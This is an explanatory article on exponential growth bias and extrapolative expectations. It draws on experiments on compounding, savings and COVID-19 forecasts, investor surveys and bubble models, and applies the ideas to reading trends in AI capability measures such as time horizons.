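# Do people underestimate or overestimate growth? Exponential growth bias, trend-chasing and the reading of AI progress

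## Two opposite mistakes about growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows by a steady percentage. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, illustrate it with the legend of a ruler who agrees to pay the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third and so on, then finds that his realm's whole harvest would not be enough. Researchers have found the bias in experiments on pollution, savings and epidemics.

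People also make the opposite mistake and expect growth to last longer than it does. Investors who have watched a price climb often expect it to keep climbing. Economists use the term "extrapolative expectations" for forecasts that project recent changes forward more strongly than the data warrant. One person can make both mistakes at once, because they affect different steps of a forecast.

### Four kinds of growth

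If x is the size of a quantity and x′ is the amount it gains per unit of time, then x′/x is its percentage growth rate. The four patterns below differ in what happens to that rate as x gets larger.

The difference is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000 because both are doublings. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, the second step would be five times as long. The steepness of a line on a logarithmic chart therefore shows the percentage growth rate.

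| Growth | Equation | Percentage rate | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x′ = c | c/x, falling | Straight line | Curve that keeps flattening |
| Exponential | x′ = rx | r, constant | Curve that keeps steepening | Straight line |
| Logistic | x′ = rx(1 − x/K) | r(1 − x/K), falling towards zero | S-curve that levels off at K | Almost straight at first, then bending over to flat |
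| Self-accelerating | x′ = rx^(1+a), with a above 0 | rx^a, rising | Curve that steepens towards the vertical | Curve that bends upwards |

Linear growth adds the same amount every period, so its percentage rate falls over time. Adding 50 to 100 is a 50% increase, but adding 50 to 300 is only a 17% increase.

Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate is constant, and so is the doubling time, which equals ln 2 divided by the continuous growth rate r. Growth of 50% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.41 and a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Exponential growth can also be slow, as when a quantity grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years. Schonger and Sele list the belief that exponential growth is always fast as a popular misconception. They consider it potentially dangerous because people who hold it may fail to recognise an exponential process in its slow early stage.

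Logistic growth has a ceiling (K). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives it by subtracting from the exponential equation a term for some limiting effect, such as overcrowding, which starts out very small and eventually dominates. When x is at 1% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of r, the rate it would have without a ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is still 90% of r. It doesn't fall to half of r until the halfway point, where the S-curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. Early data therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives two reasons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for not fitting a logistic curve to its measurements. It had seen no slowdown, and with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the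 data can produce wildly different ceilings.

In self-accelerating growth, the quantity speeds up its own growth, so each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before. If a is 1 and the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and all the doublings fit inside twenty years. The equation therefore reaches infinity after a finite time, which is 1/(a·r·x₀^a) for a starting size x₀. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen; researchers who use such models generally assume that growth will stop following the equation before then. He also shows that the equation in the table is only one way to outrun an exponential. If x′ equals x times the logarithm of x, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

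A rising percentage rate alone does not prove self-acceleration. If a shop's sales growth goes from 20% to 40% because its main competitor closed, the shop's own size did not cause the rise.

The best-known case of an accelerating curve is a forecast of world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a self-accelerating curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and published the date on which it went to infinity, Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had an error margin of five and a half years either way. The fit itself was serious. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that under the formula the population's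 doubling time would shrink from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and half a year by the end of 2025.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The errors took some three decades to appear because a change in the growth rate takes time to build up into a visible difference in the total. Anyone who checks a projection only against the current level can keep believing it long after the growth rate has changed.

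### The compounding error and the persistence error

Von Foerster's arithmetic was correct. He and his colleagues calculated what would happen if population kept growing as it had, but in Cohen's account, it didn't because people chose to have fewer children. A reader who took the date for a forecast would have made a persistence error, a mistake about how long the present growth rate (or, here, the present pattern of acceleration) will last. The ruler in the chessboard legend made a compounding error. He knew that the grains would double on every square but misjudged how many that would add up to.

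A small example separates the two mistakes. A quantity stands at 100 after growing by 50% last year. If that rate lasts five more years, the quantity will reach 100 × 1.5^5, or about 759. A forecaster who also expects 50% growth to last, but treats it as a fixed gain of 50 a year, will predict 350. If the rate does hold, her forecast will be 409 too low, and all of that shortfall will be compounding error.

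People's estimates may fall between these answers. Schonger and Sele describe a model by the economists Levy and Tasoff in which a person's belief is a weighted average of the linear and exponential projections. Here the linear projection is 350 and the exponential one is 759, so someone who weights them equally would expect 555.

Suppose instead that growth falls back to 10% a year straight away, so the quantity reaches only 161. A second forecaster, who compounds correctly but assumes that 50% growth will last, predicts 759. His forecast is 598 too high, all of which is persistence error. The forecaster who said 350 makes the same assumption, but her faulty arithmetic lowers her forecast by 409. She ends up only 189 too high, closer than the second forecaster.

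| Actual growth per year | Quantity after five years | The guess of 350 is | The guess of 759 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 161 | 189 too high | 598 too high |
| 28.5% | 350 | right | 409 too high |
| 40% | 538 | 188 too low | 221 too high |
| 50% | 759 | 409 too low | right |
| 60% | 1,049 | 699 too low | 290 too low |

The guess of 350 is right if growth is about 28.5% a year, since 1.285^5 is roughly 3.5. It is too low if growth is faster and too high if growth is slower. The two biases can offset each other, so correcting only one can make a forecast worse. A lesson in compound interest would raise the first forecaster's guess from 350 to 759, which would make her exactly right if growth holds at 50% but triple her error if growth drops to 10%. Even if a guess of 350 comes true, it doesn't prove that she reasoned well, because she may have foreseen the slowdown or made two mistakes that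 cancelled out.

The two mistakes offset each other only when growth slows. In the bottom row of the table, growth speeds up to 60%, so someone who assumes it will stay at 50% forecasts too little growth even with perfect arithmetic. If they also underestimate compounding, their forecast will be even lower. Self-accelerating growth is the extreme case, because the assumption of a constant rate gets worse with every doubling.

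The length of the forecast also matters. Over two years the straight-line guess is 200, which is too low if growth exceeds 41% a year. Over ten years the guess is 600, which is too low even if growth is just under 20% a year, and over twenty years growth of 13% is enough to make the guess too low. Failing to compound therefore matters more in long forecasts. But growth also has more time to slow, so the length of a forecast does not determine whether people will guess too low or too high.

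### Measuring growth in AI

Two measures of AI ability often come up in arguments about its growth. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one scale of general ability.

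A "time horizon" measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR stresses that, despite the name, it is not how long an AI system can work alone; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives an estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released two years after GPT-4. They also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth and makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

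For the ECI, Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that the ECI grew by some percentage. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so a steady gain in points is already a kind of compounding. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on which of these scales a person has in mind.

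The question matters in practice because AI systems now help build their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Ord worries that safety research and society's capacity to respond would not keep pace.

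*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from von Foerster's population curve and applies the same kind of law to software. Software quality follows the self-accelerating equation if AI does all the research and the gains from extra research labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For illustration only, the paper assumes an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months and an *a* of 0.39. With those values, software improves 3.1-fold in six months, compared with 2.5-fold under plain exponential growth from the same starting rate. After a year the figures are about 26-fold and 6-fold. Early on, an observer would have to distinguish two close curves using noisy measurements.

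An observer who underestimates compounding may dismiss even ordinary exponential progress until it is far along, while one who expects every spurt to last may mistake a temporary one for the start of an explosion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new type of model can raise the growth rate without any feedback from AI to AI research. METR separately assessed in 2026 whether such feedback had begun.

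## The case that people underestimate compounding growth

The forecaster who guessed 350 where steady growth leads to 759 made a common error. In experiments since the 1970s, most people have guessed too low, often many times too low, and they miss by more when the quantity grows faster or they have to look further ahead. Paying them for accuracy does not eliminate the error, and they are too confident in their own answers to look for help. If the same holds outside the laboratory, most people will keep underestimating anything that grows by a steady percentage.

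### Continuing a series of numbers

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people the beginning of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Apart from rounding, each number is 2.72 times the one before. At that rate the index reaches 22,026 in 1980, which Timmers and Wagenaar expect many readers to find hard to believe.

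Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x counts the years, people continue it as if it were y = (αe^(βb))^x. Here β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a general push upwards or downwards that doesn't depend on the growth rate. A perfect forecaster has a value of 1 for both. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was 1 or slightly more.

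Those values imply very large errors. With a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, a person multiplies the index by 1.22 each year instead of by 2.72 and expects it to reach about 400 in 1980, less than 2% of the correct figure. With the β for graphs, the forecast is about 180, barely above the level the index had already reached.

Subjects differed mainly in α. Those who came closer to the right answer were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the rest, and Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that they had settled on a range of larger answers, whatever series they saw. A follow-up paper, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that longer series did not help either. Its explanation is that people correctly apply a constant growth factor, but one that is much too small.

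Presenting growth as a decline helped far more. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a fall in square miles per person, and rising prices as a fall in the amount of petrol a dollar buys. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students 21 falling series, allowed them thirty seconds for each, and told them not to use formal mathematics. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of the students were about right, but the worst quarter improved little.

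The falling series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 should reach 3 after five more years. A student with typical values of α and β would say about 10, which is too high by a factor of three or four, whereas the typical answer to the rising version is too low by a factor of more than fifty. Some of the students instead had to name the year in which the series would fall to a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and only about a quarter of them named a year later than 1982.

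According to Timmers and Wagenaar, people do better with a falling series because the answer must lie between the last number and zero, whereas the answer to a rising series is far outside the numbers on the page. They compare the rising task to testing people's strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which cannot show who is stronger because nobody can lift it.

Their comparison also exposes a weakness in the 1975 experiment. The β of 0.20 triples when the experimenter reverses the series, so it cannot be a fixed property of human perception. It partly reflects an extremely hard task, in which the quantity may grow by 172% a year and people have to work out that rate before they can project it. Someone who answers 400 may also have read the series correctly but find it incredible that a pollution index could rise 150-fold in five years. The size of the 1975 errors is therefore a poor guide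 to everyday forecasts. The direction of the error has held up much better, because later experimenters found it with gentler growth rates, with the rate stated outright and with money at stake.

### Savings and interest

Economists wanted a formula that fits loans and savings, where the bank states the rate. Stango and Zinman kept the 1975 formula but fixed α at 1, so that a single number, β, measures a person's bias. Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, object that this version implies people misjudge growth even over one year, before any interest has compounded. It also cannot describe someone who ignores compounding and adds the same amount of interest every year, which is a common mistake.

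In their own model a person mentally splits the interest into two parts. One part, a share θ, stays in the account and earns further interest. The rest goes under the mattress. After T years at an interest rate i, she believes that a deposit P has grown to

P × [(1 + θi)^T + (1 − θ)iT].

If θ is 1, this is the correct compound-interest formula. If θ is 0, it is a straight line. Levy and Tasoff's example is a dollar that earns 9% for ten years. It grows to $2.37, but someone with a θ of 0 expects $1.90. With a deposit of $1,000 and a longer wait, the model gives the following beliefs:

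| θ | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | $1,090 | $2,367 | $31,409 |
| 0.5 | $1,090 | $2,003 | $7,616 |
| 0 (straight line) | $1,090 | $1,900 | $4,600 |

Over ten years, even the straight-line saver's estimate is only 20% too low. Over forty years, it is 85% too low. A saver who understands half of the compounding does not do much better, because she thinks the account compounds at 4.5% instead of 9%. The weighted average that Schonger and Sele use as a version of this model would put the half-biased saver's forty-year estimate higher, at about $18,000. For long forecasts, then, what "half biased" means depends heavily on the formula.

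McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years, a realistic period for a pension.

Levy and Tasoff measured how common the bias is by asking a representative sample of Americans financial questions and paying them for accurate answers. The participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third had an estimated θ of 0, and 96% had one below 1. Older and better-educated people did no better, and showing participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate made no difference.

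People with the bias tend to have poorer finances. Levy and Tasoff estimate that people with a θ of 1 have 62% more life savings than otherwise similar people with a θ of 0. Having savings could instead reduce the bias, since people with savings get more practice with interest. Stango and Zinman have somewhat better evidence that the bias itself costs people money. They found that borrowers who made larger errors on a question about interest paid higher rates on personal loans, and that the gap narrowed once the law required lenders to disclose the annual rate.

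Falling quantities can be used to test whether people treat exponential change as linear. An asset that loses 10% of its value every year is worth 59% of its original value after five years. A straight line gives 50%, and Levy and Tasoff found that people do guess too low. But the students in the 1977 experiment guessed too high, probably because their task was different. Levy and Tasoff's participants knew the rate and compounded it incorrectly, while the students had to infer the rate from a list of numbers and underestimated it. Both mistakes lead people to underestimate rising quantities, which helps explain why so many different experiments agree.

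### Confidence in wrong answers

People who know they misjudge compound growth can buy advice or use a spreadsheet. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) tested whether people would pay for such help. In the experiment, 96 students answered 32 questions about growing assets and earned up to $25 for an accurate answer. Beforehand, each student said how much they would pay for the correct answer. Students who answered without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least another $13.67 to them, but the average offer was $5.70.

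By this measure 86% of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident. On average, the students were willing to pay $4.59 for a spreadsheet, although having one did not significantly improve their answers.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, examined more closely why tools help less than expected. Their participants answered 14 questions about household finance in their heads, then again with a pocket calculator. A calculator removes mistakes in arithmetic, so any remaining error must come from not knowing what to calculate. The participants greatly overrated their unaided answers. On average they also offered more for the calculator than it was worth, and their offers for each question had little to do with how much the calculator would help. They could tell when a question was hard, but not whether a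 calculator could solve the difficulty.

### Epidemics, growth rates and doubling times

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study an exponential process that was in the news every day. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

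In the first, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They had missed the acceleration, since people who merely thought the virus was rare would have guessed too low on all five days. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

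In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that many people make this mistake and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than those of participants who had not read it, and they expressed more support for social distancing.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number fifteen days later. Half of them first made four intermediate predictions, three days apart, so that each step matched one doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who predicted only the final number. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the doublings one at a time.

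Schonger and Sele varied the way they described the growth. In the same month they told 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, about a country with 974 infections and asked how many there would be in 30 days. One group read a daily growth rate and the other read the equivalent doubling time. A further question asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the disease from the fast rate to the slow one. Nobody was supposed to use a calculator, and students of mathematics, science and engineering could not take part. Schonger and Sele report the following answers:

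| Question | Description | Median answer | Correct answer | Share guessing too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Slow growth | Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| Fast growth | 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Fast growth | Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |
| Infections avoided | From 26% to 9% a day | 8,600 | 986,330 | 94% |
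| Infections avoided | Doubling every 8 days instead of every 3 | 82,000 | 984,271 | 87% |

Giving people the doubling time removed the bias for slow growth. The median answer was slightly too high, and fewer than half of the group guessed too low. For fast growth, the doubling time reduced the median error from a factor of 67 to a factor of 4. People find it easier to double a number ten times than to multiply it by 1.26 thirty times, though the median answer of 256,000 still corresponds to only about eight doublings. Among those who read percentages, the median answer for growth of 26% a day would have been about right for 9.5% a day.

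People did worst on the last question, which matters most for policy. Anyone who underestimates how far a fast epidemic will spread also underestimates the benefit of slowing it.

Knowing about the bias did not stop these students from showing it. When Schonger and Sele showed them the fast-growth question again and asked how most others had answered, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling group said others had guessed too low or far too low. Yet the percentage group's own median answer had just been 15,000, when the correct answer was a million.

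The scale of a graph also affects how much people underestimate growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants continued epidemic curves. They underestimated most on ordinary scales and when the epidemic was already well advanced. Forecasts from logarithmic charts were more accurate. Exponential growth is a straight line on those charts, and people are good at extending straight lines.

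### Growth that continues by assumption

In almost all of these tasks, the experimenter decides how long the growth will last, which is the question that gives real forecasters the most trouble. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to suppose that nothing would stop the trend. Levy and Tasoff's assets earned a fixed rate, and the infections in Schonger and Sele's question were stipulated to grow by 26% a day for 30 days. The numbers were also free of noise. Because participants didn't have to judge how long the growth would last, they could make a compounding error but not a persistence error. Schonger and Sele note that most real exponential processes hit some limit.

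The third study by Lammers and colleagues is the exception. Its participants knew how fast cases were doubling at the time, but they were forecasting a real epidemic that could slow down, and it did. The United States ended March 2020 with about 200,000 recorded cases. Five more doublings would have meant 6.4 million by the middle of April, roughly ten times what the country actually recorded. The intermediate guesses made people better at compounding, but a participant who correctly compounded the stated growth rate would have made a worse forecast than one whose guess was much too low for that rate.

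Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecasting scenario, claimed in 2026 that people more often extrapolate AI trends too timidly than too credulously. Exponential growth bias would produce that pattern. Starting from o3's time horizon of about 110 minutes, four more doublings at METR's seven-month pace would have brought it to about 29 hours. Someone extrapolating linearly would have added 55 minutes every seven months and expected five and a half hours.

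But people who follow AI closely usually see the trend as a doubling time or a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the two forms in which the bias is weakest. If their forecasts are still too low, the more likely cause is that they doubt the trend will last. The experiments on compounding provide almost no evidence on whether such doubts tend to be too strong or too weak.

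## The case that investors expect recent gains to last

Stock markets are a good place to study how long people expect growth to last, because pollsters have asked investors for decades what returns they expect, and we can compare their answers with what prices did next. Investors become more optimistic after prices have risen, even though returns have then been no better than usual and often worse. They also invest according to these beliefs. In economists' models and in laboratory markets, their buying pushes prices up further, which seems to confirm their expectations until the trend ends. If people judge other kinds of growth in the same way, they will usually expect booms to last longer than they do.

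### What investors expect after prices rise

Greenwood and Shleifer's *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014) draws on six American surveys from 1963 to 2011. It relies most on a Gallup poll that asked individual investors how optimistic they were about the stock market over the next twelve months. The market's return over the previous twelve months accounts for 61% of the variation in the poll's results (a correlation of 0.78). After a year in which prices rose by 20%, the average investor expected a return about 1.8 percentage points higher for the following year than after a year in which prices were flat.

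A shift of 1.8 points is modest, since nobody in this example expects another 20%. It would be reasonable if good years tended to follow good years. Greenwood and Shleifer checked whether returns were higher when investors expected higher returns. If investors were right on average, each extra point of expected return would go with one extra point of actual return. In the Gallup data, each extra point went with an actual return that was 2 points lower over the next year and 7.5 points lower over the next three years.

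The one-year estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% range from roughly −4.8 to 0.9. The true relation could be zero, but it is unlikely to be 1, the value that accurate expectations would produce.

The table gives results for all six surveys. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

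| Survey | Respondents | Variation explained by the past year's return | t-statistic for the next year's return | t-statistic for the next three years' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Individual investors | 61% | −1.4 | −4.9 |
| Graham–Harvey | Chief financial officers | 13% | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| American Association of Individual Investors | Members | 14% | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Investors Intelligence | Investment newsletters | 19% | −2.3 | −3.2 |
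| Shiller | Wealthy individuals | 0.2% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Michigan | Households | 19% | −4.0 | Too few surveys |

All eleven t-statistics are negative, but only four are below −2. The eleven results are also not independent, because the surveys cover many of the same years. The Gallup data span about fifteen years, which include two major crashes and only five non-overlapping three-year periods. In the Shiller survey, optimism was almost unrelated to the past year's return, although it rose when prices were high relative to dividends.

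The pattern is clearest at the extremes of the Gallup series, which Greenwood and Shleifer convert into percentage returns. Investors were most optimistic in January 2000, when they expected a return of 14.3%, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 40% over the next three years. They were most pessimistic in February 2009, when they expected 3.9%, and the index rose by about 50% over the next year.

### How quickly investors forget

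Greenwood and Shleifer also estimated how much weight investors give to older returns. Their formula is

expected return = a + b × (w₀R₀ + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …), with wⱼ = λʲ / (1 + λ + λ² + …).

R₀ is the market's return in the latest quarter, R₁ is the return in the quarter before, and so on. The weights add up to 1. The number b measures how strongly expectations respond to past returns, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how slowly investors forget them.

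Across the surveys, λ averages 0.56, so each quarter counts for 56% as much as the one after it. The latest quarter gets 44% of the weight, the three before it get 25%, 14% and 8%, and all earlier quarters share the remaining 10%. A gain in the latest quarter therefore raises expectations almost six times as much as the same gain three quarters earlier, though both add the same amount to the year's return.

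A careful forecaster using the formula would also choose a positive b if returns persisted from one quarter to the next. Investors go wrong by raising their expectations after a run of gains when past returns give them little reason to.

The same formula fits opinions about individual companies. Da, Huang and Jin (2018), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, studied a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by how well they would do over the coming week. The data cover 1,045 users and 293 stocks in 2016 and 2017. Users favoured stocks that had recently done well, and a return from four weeks earlier affected their rankings 9% as much as one from the latest week.

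The highest-ranked stocks then did worse than the rest. A strategy of buying the lowest-ranked stocks and selling the highest-ranked ones earned about 0.07% a day, or almost 18% a year, after adjustment for standard risk factors but before the cost of rebuilding the portfolio every week. Da and colleagues also used the formula to predict rankings for stocks that the website never listed, and those with high predicted rankings also did worse the next week.

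Users responded more to losses than to gains, so they were not simply too hopeful. A gain more than a week or so old had no clear effect on the rankings, while a loss still counted against a stock twelve weeks later. Past returns also explain only about 6% of the variation in the rankings. The rest of the variation predicted poor returns just as well, so extrapolation was only one of the mistakes that led users to favour stocks that did poorly.

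Financial professionals on the site made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Their rankings depended less on past returns and reflected returns over a longer period. A return took more than two months to lose 90% of its influence on a professional, compared with about one month for everyone else.

### How extrapolation can create a bubble

If many investors buy because prices have risen, their buying raises prices again. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, worked out what follows in a model with two kinds of traders. Fundamental traders, 30% of the total, compare the price of an asset with what it is likely to pay out. The other 70% are extrapolators, who mostly follow a growth signal, X, but give about a tenth of their attention to whether the asset is overpriced. The growth signal is an average of past price changes in which recent ones count most,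 and it changes every quarter as follows:

new X = 0.9 × old X + 0.1 × latest price change.

In the main example, there is no news for ten quarters and the price equals the asset's fundamental value. Then four quarters of good news raise the expected payout by 2, 4, 6 and 6, or 18 in total. The price rises, as it should, but the rise also increases X, so extrapolators buy from the fundamental traders and push the price above the asset's value.

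Within two quarters the asset is so overpriced that the fundamental traders have sold all their shares. In the model they cannot sell short, which would mean borrowing shares to sell and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. They can no longer hold the price down, and the extrapolators are left trading with each other. Each rise strengthens the growth signal and leads to more buying. The price keeps climbing for about a year after the last good news and ends up more than 36 higher, twice the rise the news justified.

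The bubble then collapses without any bad news. Under the equation, X falls whenever the latest price change is smaller than X. Suppose X is 5 and the price goes up by 3. The new X is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3, or 4.8, so extrapolators are less enthusiastic even though they have just made money. They want fewer shares, so the next rise is smaller and X drops again. Eventually the price falls, which lowers X much faster. The fundamental traders return once the asset is cheap enough.

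Bubbles are hard to recognise partly because overpricing lags behind the news that causes it. Once the fundamental traders have left, a piece of good news adds about 0.9 times its size to the overpricing after one quarter, but 2.3 times its size after four quarters. An observer may therefore find nothing in the latest headlines that explains the price.

Larger amounts of good news can set off what Barberis and colleagues call a price spiral. The asset becomes so expensive that even some extrapolators sell, starting with those paying most attention to its value. The most enthusiastic buyers remain and bid the price still higher. In one example, about half of the extrapolators have sold by the time the price peaks.

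The fundamental traders in this model do not understand how extrapolators think. In *X-CAPM*, Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) found that even fully rational traders, who do understand this, would offset only part of the overpricing. They know extrapolators will keep buying for a while after a rise, so they would miss further gains by selling everything at once. In a market split equally between rational traders and extrapolators, annual price changes vary 30% more than they would if everyone were rational.

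These models show that extrapolation is enough to produce a bubble, but not that it caused any particular one. The speed at which X fades comes from survey data, but the sequence of good news was chosen to illustrate the mechanism. One distinctive prediction of the model is that trading becomes heavy after large gains, because small changes of mind among excited extrapolators lead to large trades. This fits data from four real bubbles, in which past returns strongly predicted trading volume.

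### Bubbles in laboratory markets

Nobody can measure exactly what a real company is worth, so a high price may reflect a reasonable hope that did not come true. An experimenter can remove that doubt by choosing what an asset will pay. In a 1988 study, Smith, Suchanek and Williams let people trade an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. All the traders knew the odds. In one 15-period version, the average dividend was 24 cents, so the asset was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment.

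In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose well above the asset's value and then crashed. They should have fallen steadily, because the asset's value could only decline. The only growth the traders could extrapolate was the rise in prices they had created themselves. Bubbles were less common, but still occurred, when the traders had taken part before.

Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair (2007) ran similar markets and asked traders to predict future prices. Most first-time traders did not foresee the downturn. Experienced traders knew that one would come but usually expected it later than it came. This is a clear persistence error, because they had already seen how such a boom ends.

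In *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2013), Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes analysed markets in which people made forecasts and a computer did the trading. The computer set each price by adding a dividend of 3 to the average forecast of the next price and dividing the total by 1.05, to allow for interest of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's fundamental value, the price is 63/1.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so high forecasts nearly come true.

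Prices in several of these markets grew faster than exponentially. As the price climbed, the forecasters expected its percentage growth rate to rise rather than stay the same, and the price followed their forecasts. This self-acceleration happened even though the asset paid no more than before.

The forecasters were not clearly making a mistake. They earned money for accurate forecasts, and while the bubble lasted, someone who predicted a return to 60 would have done badly. The market also had no fundamental traders to sell as the price rose. Extrapolation reinforces itself most easily in markets like this one, where forecasts largely determine the price.

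### Weak links between beliefs and trades

Investors' survey answers matter less for prices if investors don't act on them. In *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) compared the survey answers of clients of Vanguard, a large investment company, with their portfolios. Clients who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.65 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. Correcting for errors in measuring beliefs raises the figure to 1.1 points, still well below the 4.25 implied by a standard model of investment.

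Someone who becomes five points more optimistic would therefore move three to six per cent of their portfolio into shares, where the standard model implies 21%. This is a serious problem for bubble models that assume extrapolators trade fully on their beliefs. Optimism and trading are still linked, since Greenwood and Shleifer found a correlation of 0.69 between optimism in the Gallup poll and the flow of money into share funds. The surveys are also still evidence of what people forecast, because someone can sincerely expect a boom to continue without changing how their pension is invested.

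Investors also differ from one another, which is a more important limit for forecasting. Giglio and colleagues report that some people are persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic, and that these differences are much larger than changes in the average between surveys. Recent returns explain little of the overall variation. Evidence on professional investors is mixed, and some studies have found that asset managers expect higher returns when prices are low, the opposite of what extrapolators expect.

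Extrapolation also doesn't mean that the average forecast is too high. In early 2020 Vanguard reported that the investors it surveyed expected returns of about 5% over the next year and 6% a year over the next ten, less than shares had returned over the previous thirty years. The evidence for extrapolation is about how expectations change after gains and losses, and they can change in the wrong direction while still being too low on average.

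### How often steep rises end in crashes

Histories of bubbles tend to leave out booms that didn't end badly. The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and has argued that nobody can reliably identify one in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested his view against every steep rise in an American industry's share prices between 1928 and 2012, whether or not a crash followed.

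They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Health-care shares were among the 19 that avoided such a fall. They more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

Crashes were much more common after larger rises. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the chance of a crash was 20% when an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017) gives the chance as 14% in a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928. The chance of a further 40% gain fell after very large rises.

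Yet average returns after the 40 rises were about the same as the market's, because the industries that did not crash often did very well. For example, if half of a group lose 40% and the other half gain 60%, the group gains 10% on average. Crashes were also difficult to time. Even in the 21 cases that ended in one, prices rose another 30% on average after first meeting the criteria and peaked about six months later.

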